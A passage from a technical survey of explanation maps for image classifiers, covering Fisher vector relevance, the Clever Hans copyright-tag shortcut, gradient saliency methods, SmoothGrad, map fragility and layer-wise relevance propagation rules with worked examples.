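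*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) adapts the three steps to these vectors. The first step is simple because the SVM is linear in the normalised vector. The second is harder because patches can add negative as well as positive amounts to an entry. Suppose two patches add 1.01 and −1.00 to an entry with a relevance of 0.1. They sum to 0.01, so dividing the relevance in proportion gives the patches 10.1 and −10. The total is still 0.1, but two patches that almost cancel out would dominate the map.

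Moving the denominator away from zero by a constant, ε, prevents these extreme values. With ε = 1, the patches receive 0.1 and about −0.099, but the total falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, so the map is no longer complete. Bach and colleagues tested such maps by replacing patch descriptions with random samples from the mixture, in order of relevance, and measuring how the score fell. The best maps came from ε = 100. Their Fisher vector maps therefore show which patches matter relative to one another, but the values can't be read as exact shares of the score.

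### Wool, water and a copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* compares a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. The table lists the average precision (in per cent) and what the maps mainly marked in the examples.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Fisher vector maps | Network maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | Wool, some grass | Outline of the sheep |
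| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | Water below the boat | Boat |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | Copyright tag | Horse |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | | |

The accuracy comparison is not entirely even. Bach and colleagues took a network pretrained on another image collection and trained it further on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier used only the 2007 edition. They scored the network on one central crop per image, to match the maps. Averaging over several crops raised its mean to 75.9.

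Bach and colleagues attribute most of the network's advantage on sheep to its ability to model the animal's shape. The maps are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The network also had more training data, and it received images at a lower resolution, which makes wool harder to detect. Testing the explanation would require changing the outline and the texture separately and measuring both scores.

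Bach and colleagues introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio to measure how much a classifier uses context across all classes. It is the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box divided by the average inside it. If 100 pixels inside the box have a total relevance of 2 and 300 pixels outside have a total of 3, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, even though most of the relevance lies outside the box. The measure makes sense only for positive relevance. If a boat had a negative total, as in the maps of Uijlings and colleagues, and its surroundings were positive, the ratio would be negative.

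The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, with especially high values for boats and aeroplanes. Its ratios were also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which share indoor scenes as a background. The ratios were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which share streets as a background, so the background can't help tell them apart. The ratio for sheep was low too, even though the classifier used wool rather than the animal's shape. A low ratio shows that the relevance is concentrated on the object, but not which of the object's features matter.

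The boat maps agree with those of Uijlings and colleagues, who used a different vocabulary and kernel. Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water. This weakness is hard to see from the benchmark scores, because the two classifiers differ by only about six percentage points on the boat class.

For horses, the difference was only about one point. Yet in the example image, the Fisher vector map placed almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. The average map for the horse class was also strongest in that corner. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from the image, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's map stayed much the same.

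### Adding the tag to a car

In a later paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, the same group (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported that about one-fifth of the horse images contained the tag. Cutting it out considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but had almost no effect on the network's. They then added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

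The researchers confirmed that the tag mattered by changing the image and recording the classifier's output. This test is stronger evidence than the map alone because the output does not depend on how the map divides relevance.

The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. As Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) recount in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional cues in his handler's expression and posture. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the name is now also used for machine learning models that rely on shortcuts in the training data instead of the relevant features.

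Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that a person can inspect a few groups of relevance maps instead of thousands of individual maps. SpRAy computes a map for each image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which uses the similarities between pairs of maps. The clustering also produces eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are clearly separate.

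SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on horse images: detecting a horse and rider, a tag in portrait-format images, a tag in landscape-format images, and hurdles or other signs of riding. These strategies help explain how the classifier could score 80 per cent when only a fifth of the images had a tag. The same tag produced two groups, presumably because it sits in a different part of the map in each format. SpRAy might therefore fail to group images that share a shortcut if the shortcut appears in a different place in each one.

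SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which needed square inputs. *Analyzing Classifiers* padded rectangular photographs to a square by repeating the nearest pixels, which turns a strip of sky into a plain blue band. The network had learned to use such bands as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

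The finding weakens the 2015 comparison's conclusion that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. "Aeroplane" had one of the lowest outside-inside ratios for the network, but an average over a class can hide a different strategy in some of its images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also made maps for networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, the maps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table so that the ball passed over the same switch again and again. Doing this on a real machine would probably end the game. SpRAy doesn't show whether such a strategy is acceptable, so a person still has to judge each group. Pathak and colleagues note that SpRAy also needs large amounts of data and computation. They mention a later method, Class Artifact Compensation, for correcting a trained model.

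### Why the maps are coarse

A bag-of-visual-words map can't be sharper than the patches it is computed from. The SIFT patches in the polygon experiment were up to 36 pixels wide, so relevance spilled over the edges of the shapes onto the blank background. Uijlings and colleagues reduced the problem by using patches of 8 × 8 pixels instead of 16 × 16. The larger patches gave maps that looked like blurred versions of the 8 × 8 maps, but made the classifier slightly more accurate, with a mean average precision of 0.59 instead of 0.57.

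Dividing relevance evenly among a patch's pixels adds to the blur. If a patch contains a sharp edge and some plain wall, the edge produces most of the SIFT values, but the wall pixels receive as much relevance as the edge pixels. This may explain some of the Fisher vector classifier's higher outside-inside ratios, because a patch on the border of a bounding box passes relevance to both sides. The network's maps are less affected by this problem.

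Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, divided the relevance further. They calculated the relevance of each number in a SIFT description, added up the eight directions in each of the 16 cells, and spread each total over that cell only. This makes the map 16 times finer, so a 36-pixel patch has cells nine pixels wide. For a photograph labelled "chair", the finer map showed that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself. This was difficult to see in the coarse map. In a picture of a dog in the snow, the finer map showed strong relevance on black pebbles that looked like eyes.

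Relevance is still divided equally among the pixels within a cell. For some descriptions, it cannot be divided even this finely. The PASCAL VOC classifier from the first paper by Bach and colleagues also used colour quantiles, such as the value that half the pixels in a region fall below. Every pixel in the region helps determine that value, but the value does not show where in the region the dark or bright pixels were.

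## Maps from the gradient of the class score

A gradient map is finer than a map built from visual words because the class score has a separate derivative for every pixel. But these derivatives measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, so unlike the values in a visual-word map, they don't divide the score among the pixels.

### Explaining one decision at a time

Early methods for finding which input features matter to a classifier usually gave one answer for the whole training set. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explained each decision separately. For a two-class classifier, the paper's "explanation vector" for an input x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), where p(x) is the probability of the positive class for input x.

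A support vector machine (SVM) returns a score instead of a probability, and the gradient of that score can point away from the positive class. Suppose the negative training examples lie on the left and the positive ones on the right. With a common type of kernel, the score approaches zero far from all the examples. To the left of them all, the score is negative, so it rises toward zero as a point moves further left. Baehrens and colleagues avoid this by fitting a second classifier that imitates the SVM's labels and estimates probabilities from nearby examples. They use the gradient of this second classifier, so two SVMs that agree on every label get identical explanations.

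They tested this on 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten 2s and 8s. The imitation disagreed with the SVM on 2 per cent of the test images. For a 2, the explanation vector typically marked the strokes that would complete an 8. Adding these strokes step by step turned some of the 2s into 8s, but for several test images the vector did not lead to the other digit. A gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step, so that direction may be wrong for a large one.

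In a second experiment, the gradients could be checked against independent knowledge of the right answer, which is usually unavailable for image maps. Baehrens and colleagues trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They averaged the gradients over 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, while the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. The individual gradients also showed that epoxides, which make most compounds more likely to cause mutations, had almost no effect on the prediction for steroids, which chemists already knew to be immune to them.

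The gradient is zero wherever the probability is at its maximum, even if an input is decisive. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives there, which can show which input matters but not in which direction. If the probability is flat around the input, derivatives provide no information. Class scores can also level off, which is called saturation. This is one reason to compare the image with a baseline instead.

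### From the gradient to an object's location

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to convolutional networks. A network's class score S_c is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The entries of the gradient w act like the weights of a linear classifier, and a single backward pass computes all of them. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map's value is 0.7. The map doesn't show which colour the value came from or whether more of that colour would raise or lower the score. For each photograph, they average the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions.

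They expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object and used the maps to locate objects in ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet competition. Their program combined the map with GraphCut, a classical segmentation method. In its original interactive form, a person marks a few pixels as object or background, and GraphCut assigns the rest. Here the map replaced the person:

1. The program computes a map for each of the network's five most likely classes.
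2. Pixels above the map's 95 per cent quantile supply the typical colours of the object, and pixels below its 30 per cent quantile supply those of the background.
3. GraphCut uses these colours to divide the whole image into object and background.
4. The program draws a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

The colour step was necessary because the map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

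| System | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Competition winner, trained for localisation | 29.9% |
| Gradient map with GraphCut | 46.4% |
| Simonyan and colleagues' 2012 entry (part-based models and Fisher vectors) | 50.0% |

The network was trained only on image labels, yet it outperformed a system trained on object locations. This shows that the gradient carries some information about where objects are. It is unclear how much of the result came from the map, because GraphCut also helped determine the boxes and the map was not compared with a simpler starting point, such as the centre of the image. The task also requires the right label, so a better classifier would reduce the error even if the boxes were no more accurate.

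Nor does localisation measure faithfulness, because a network may recognise an object by its surroundings.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had a different aim. They wanted to see which pattern in an image activates a particular unit inside the network. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and works back to the pixels in three repeated steps:

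- **Unpooling.** Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small region. The deconvnet puts each value back at the position the maximum came from, which it recorded on the way up.
- **Rectification.** It sets negative values in the returning signal to zero.
- **Filtering.** It applies the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

In one case, the image patches that most strongly activated one feature map seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that the feature map responded to the grass in the background.

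Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet's unpooling and filtering steps are the same operations that backpropagation performs at pooling and convolutional layers. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a signal back if the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it back if the signal itself is positive.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal on only if both the signal and the ReLU's original input are positive. Their network had no max-pooling, so a deconvnet had no recorded positions to use and failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. The table applies all three rules to four units.

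| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal arriving from above | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is active and lowers the score, but only the plain gradient shows this. Unit 3 is inactive, so a tiny change in its input cannot affect the score, yet the deconvnet passes on 0.9. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation can identify negative influences.

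Dropping negative signals can also give a nonzero value to a pixel that has no influence on the score. Suppose one pixel feeds two identical ReLUs, and the score is the first output minus the second. The score is zero whatever the pixel's brightness. The plain gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, but guided backpropagation removes the −1 and gives the pixel a value of 1. A guided backpropagation map therefore shows neither sensitivity nor contribution in the strict sense. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient.

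Implementations also vary in which ReLUs they change. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests two versions of each modified rule, one that changes only the ReLUs in convolutional layers and one that changes every ReLU in the network.

Springenberg and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation because its maps looked cleaner and sharper. The maps look enough like edge images that researchers later tested whether they depend on the network's weights.

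### Why plain gradient maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps often contain scattered bright pixels with no obvious connection to the object. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues considered two explanations: the network may depend on these pixels, or the derivatives may fluctuate so sharply that their values at a single image mean little.

As evidence for the second explanation, they took a correctly classified photograph and moved in small steps towards a copy with a little random noise added. The two images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed considerably along the way, because the gradient can jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

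Such a derivative can be misleading even when the score depends on only one pixel. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness, with a tiny zigzag on top whose slope alternates between 3 and −3. The derivative is then 3.5 at half of the points and −2.5 at the other half. The average of these values, 0.5, describes the overall trend, but neither value does so alone.

SmoothGrad takes this kind of average. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps:

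M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues obtained the clearest maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With enough copies, the result is the gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of the image. This measures something slightly different from the plain gradient, and it depends on how the network handles noise that a person could easily see.

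In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on uniform backgrounds and seemed worst at distinguishing two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog. Smilkov and colleagues made these comparisons by eye. They call their explanation of the noise a conjecture and acknowledge that SmoothGrad may work for other reasons, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

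Display choices also affect how noisy a map looks. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map may be almost entirely black unless the program caps them, for example at the 99th percentile. Taking the absolute values of the gradients made the maps of ImageNet photographs clearer. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, even though they belong to the same class.

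*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) offers another explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, its hypothesis is that irrelevant features can have positive values at a ReLU, so backpropagation gives them a non-zero gradient too. The paper's method, RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation by the signal from the layer above and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the same as guided backpropagation, while higher thresholds remove more of the map. Unlike SmoothGrad, RectGrad is built on the assumption that weak signals are noise, so a clean map does not confirm the hypothesis.

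### Changing the map but not the label

If the gradient fluctuates between images that look the same, someone can search for an image that gives a misleading map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) did this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, using perturbations too small to see. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the perturbations changed the maps from plain gradients and from two baseline methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The maps shifted to features that a person would not consider important, while the predicted labels stayed the same.

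A score equal to the larger of two pixel values is enough to produce the effect:

| Pixel values | Score | Gradient | Average gradient under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.47, 0.53) |

Changing each pixel by 0.01 leaves the score at 1 but moves the entire gradient from the first pixel to the second. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 it gives nearly the same map for both images.

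The cause is curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next, as Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019). In the example, all the curvature lies where the two pixels are equal. A network has many such boundaries, and an image has so many pixels that tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, for 1,000 small photographs. The two directions can be perpendicular, so the map may be unstable even when the label is stable.

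Researchers disagree about what this instability means. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that a valid explanation should stay roughly constant for nearby inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues reply, in effect, that the network may be at fault, since a method that measures sensitivity at a single image can give different maps for two nearby images and be correct for both. The example supports them, because both gradients are exact. A stable map is more useful to someone who wants to know about a kind of image rather than one exact set of pixel values. But stability is not evidence that a map is faithful, since a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

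The other remedy is to train a smoother network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) reports that some training methods designed to keep predictions stable also stabilise the maps. Retraining changes the classifier, so it cannot help explain an existing one.

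### Adding the same function to every class score

A more basic objection concerns the class score itself. The last step of most classifiers, the softmax, turns the scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can depend on the image. If a network adds any function g(x) of the image x to all its scores, its predictions stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g(x).

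The four-pixel classifier from the beginning illustrates this. For the image (3, 1, 0, 5), the "boat" weights (2, −1, 4, 0) give a score of 5. Suppose a second class, "car", has weights (1, 1, 0, 0), which give a score of 4. We can then add ten times the brightness of pixel 4 to both scores.

| | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for boat and car | 5 and 4 | 55 and 54 |
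| Probability of boat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the boat score | (2, −1, 4, 0) | (2, −1, 4, 10) |
| Gradient of the boat probability | (0.20, −0.39, 0.79, 0) | (0.20, −0.39, 0.79, 0) |

In the altered classifier, pixel 4 has the highest sensitivity, although it still has no effect on the probabilities.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a function into VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. They then made maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The maps based on class scores highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog, while the maps based on probabilities stayed the same as before the change.

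The change required no retraining, and further training would not remove it, because it has no effect on the training loss. Lerma and Lucas contrast this case, where the corner has no influence on the label, with the horse photographs, where a map that marks the corner is accurate because the classifier uses the copyright tag there.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that gave the same outputs even though their inputs differed by a constant shift, such as pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but the product of gradient and input gave different maps.

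Taking the gradient of the probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did, removes the problem with the score shift, but the map then also reflects the other classes' scores. The gradient becomes very small when the network is confident. In the two-class example, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two score gradients, and at p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. The difference itself, here (1, −2, 4, 0), doesn't have this factor and doesn't change when a common function is added to both scores, but it explains the preference for "boat" over "car" rather than the score for "boat" alone.

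Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the training loss, which the score shift also leaves unchanged, is unreliable too. Adding a wave with a tiny height and a very short wavelength to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient, much like the zigzag above.

The score-shift argument shows that a classifier's predictions do not determine the gradient of a class score. The gradient still describes that score correctly, since the altered boat score does depend on pixel 4. The argument also does not show that ordinary training produces such misleading functions. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable structure when the predictions do not require it.

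They suggest that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If exp(f_i(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class i, the gradient of f_i shows how to make the image more typical of that class. The map would then have structure because the network has partly learned the structure of the images.

To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, score matching, that brings the implicit model closer to the real images, another a term that does the opposite, and a third a penalty on large gradients. They generated images by following each network's gradients and had a separate classifier label them.

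| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how well the network still classified the images. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the one trained in the opposite way did worst. Because the best two networks might just cope better with altered images, they repeated the test on the standard network, using the maps from all four. The maps from the best two were more accurate than the standard network's own gradient map at identifying the pixels it didn't need.

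This result fits their hypothesis, but it would also make sense if all four networks used similar features and two of them had less noisy gradients. In either case, a map can do well in a removal test without capturing anything specific to the network being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores to interpret classifiers. If people must use these gradients, they recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty, though such networks were less accurate than the standard network in this experiment.

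### Gradient maps of training images

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) also uses gradients, but to find which parts of which training images led to a prediction. The method computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on a training image, and does the same for the test image. The more closely the two changes agree in direction, the more the training image supports the prediction. The map is the gradient of this agreement with respect to the training image's pixels, smoothed with SmoothGrad using 50 copies and 10 per cent noise.

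In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map marked the person when the test image was of a person and the dog when the test image was of a dog. Bacha and George also used the method to find training images that caused errors and to reveal small patches that the network had learned as shortcuts. To check the maps, they masked parts of the training images and retrained the network. Because the method starts from the loss, adding a common function to all the class scores would not change these maps. They still depend on derivatives at individual images, as the 2013 maps do, so they also need smoothing.

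## Passing relevance backward layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels, as the maps for visual words do, unlike gradient maps. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for both visual-word classifiers and neural networks. In a neural network, LRP passes the score back through the layers instead of through vector entries and patches.

### The conservation condition

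LRP starts by setting the relevance of the output to the class score f(x). It then assigns a relevance R to every unit in every layer, so that each layer has the same total:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = Σ_i R_i (layer below) = … = Σ_p R_p (pixels)

Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, and each of those units adds up the shares it receives from above. If every unit passes on exactly the relevance it has, the total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

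Many maps satisfy this condition. The four-pixel classifier had contributions of (6, −1, 0, 0) and a score of 5. Dividing the score in proportion to each contribution's absolute value gives (4.29, 0.71, 0, 0). These values also add up to 5, but pixel 2 now counts as evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues use this kind of division as a counterexample. They describe LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so producing a particular map requires a further rule.

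### Rules for dividing relevance

A unit j in a typical network multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_ij, which gives the contributions z_ij = x_i w_ij. It adds these and a bias b_j to get z_j, and then applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The simplest rule divides the unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Here R_i←j is the relevance that input i receives from unit j. The formula doesn't contain the derivative of the nonlinear function, so it works even for functions without one. The bias absorbs a fraction b_j / z_j of the unit's relevance, which doesn't reach any input unless the program redistributes it.

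The **ε rule** prevents the extreme shares that arise when contributions nearly cancel, as it did for Fisher vectors. It adds ε to a positive z_j or subtracts it from a negative one. This loses some relevance at every layer.

The **αβ rule** deals with cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) R_j, with α + β = 1

The plus signs mark the positive contributions and their sum, and the minus signs mark the negative contributions and their sum. With α = 1 and β = 0, only inputs that increased z_j receive relevance. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs that increased z_j share twice the unit's relevance, and the inputs that decreased z_j share the negative of the unit's relevance.

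### One network, several answers

Consider a network with inputs a = 1 and b = 2, two hidden units and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(3a − b) = 1
- h₂ = ReLU(b) = 2
- score = 2h₁ + h₂ = 4

Each hidden unit contributes 2 to the score, so the simplest rule gives each a relevance of 2. Since h₂ depends only on b, it passes all its relevance to b. The other unit, h₁, receives 3 from a and −2 from b, which add up to 1, so its relevance of 2 is divided into 3/1 × 2 = 6 for a and −2/1 × 2 = −4 for b. In total, a has a relevance of 6 and b has −4 + 2 = −2.

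The positive-only rule ignores the negative contribution to h₁, so a receives 2 from h₁ and b receives 2 from h₂. The table also shows two other settings. For α = 2 and β = −1, we assume that a unit with no negative contributions passes on its relevance once, since doubling it would break conservation.

| Rule | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
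| ε = 1 | 2.4 | −0.53 | 1.87 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (positive only) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three of the four maps add up to the score, but they disagree on whether b helped, hurt or made no difference overall.

Removing the inputs one at a time supports a different rule for each input. Setting b to zero raises the score from 4 to 6, which agrees with the simplest rule's −2. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 2, to 2, which agrees with the positive-only rule. The simplest rule's relevance of 6 for a is calculated as if h₁ kept falling at the same rate until a reached zero, but h₁ reaches zero once a drops to 2/3.

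### When LRP equals gradient times input

The gradient of the score in this example is (6, −1). Multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2) gives (6, −2), the same result as the simplest rule. Ancona and colleagues explain this match by showing that the ε rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, which replaces the derivative at each nonlinear step with the ratio of output to input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative.

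The ε rule therefore gives the same map as gradient times input if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, the biases stay in the denominator and ε is negligible. Ancona et al. credit Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. with proving this in 2016. The result doesn't cover the αβ rule or networks that multiply units together.

With other nonlinear functions, the two methods can differ greatly. The tanh function levels off at 1, so at an input of 2 its derivative is only 0.07, while the ratio of output to input is 0.48. The ε rule can therefore give relevance to inputs whose gradient is close to zero. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio can become extremely large near zero. At an input of 0.01, it is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids because it concentrated the relevance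 on a few inputs.

The equivalence is surprising because Bach and colleagues had argued against using the gradient at the image. They wanted to explain why the score differs from zero, where their classifier is undecided, but this gradient may point towards a nearby peak instead of the boundary between the classes. They therefore proposed a Taylor expansion around a root point, a similar image with a score of zero, as they had done for χ² kernels.

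For a ReLU network without biases, the two approaches are compatible. Multiplying all inputs by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number and leaves the gradient unchanged. So the gradient at the image is the same as at a nearly black copy of it, and a fully black image has a score of zero. In effect, the ε rule uses black as its root point, however different black is from the photograph.

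A better root for the whole network is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original image, in which case the difference between them reveals little. Searching along the line towards an image of another class will probably produce something unlike any real photograph.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) find a separate root point for each unit. A single unit is a much simpler function than the whole network, so its roots have a known formula. The method also requires every relevance to be zero or positive. Because relevance is also conserved, an image with a score of zero gets a map of all zeros.

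For h₁ in the example, a root is any pair of inputs with 3a − b = 0. Deep Taylor decomposition chooses one according to the values the inputs can take. The unit's relevance of 2 then divides as follows:

| Possible inputs | Root point (a, b) | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | (0.7, 2.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | w² |
| Zero or more | (0.67, 2) | 2 | 0 | z⁺ |
| Between 0 and 4 | (0.8, 2.4) | 1.2 | 0.8 | z^B |

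The w² rule uses the nearest root, so it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, here 9 and 1. The z⁺ rule changes only inputs with positive weights, so b stays at 2 and a receives all the relevance. It is the same as the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The z^B rule, for inputs with a lower and an upper limit, moves a towards its minimum and b towards its maximum. This gives b some relevance because raising b would have reduced h₁ further.

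The derivation gives a reason to use different rules in different layers. Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so the z^B rule suits the first layer. Later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so they can use the z⁺ rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the general practice as choosing a dedicated rule for each type of layer.

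Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network with one hidden layer that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A map based on squared gradients put considerable relevance on the empty image border. A Taylor expansion around a single root for the whole network lost much of the score. The w² and z^B rules conserved it, and the z^B map also followed the digit's shape more closely.

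The theory relies on strong assumptions. The biases must be zero or negative, and a unit's relevance must be a known function of its inputs. In a deeper network, that relevance also depends on the layers above, so Montavon and colleagues have to approximate the function. The theory also requires relevance to be positive, which assumes that no pixel counts against the class. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption didn't hold for the tasks they tested.

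A positive map may look cleaner because it leaves out the negative evidence. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, compared five settings on 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the class score fell. On both collections, ε = 1 scored best, α = 2 with β = −1 scored second to last, and the positive-only rule scored last. Both αβ settings gave smooth maps, which may be a disadvantage in a test that ranks individual pixels.

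The best value of ε for one classifier isn't necessarily the best for another, because the effect of ε depends on the size of the sums it stabilises.

### From selective tuning to excitation backpropagation

The positive-only rule also has a counterpart in the study of human attention, John Tsotsos's selective tuning model. This model starts from an output, whereas Koch and Ullman's winner-take-all network works from the image alone. After an image has passed up through a pyramid of units, the model selects an output unit and then the strongest of the units that feed it. It repeats this layer by layer down to the input. The resulting attention map is binary because each unit is either selected or not.

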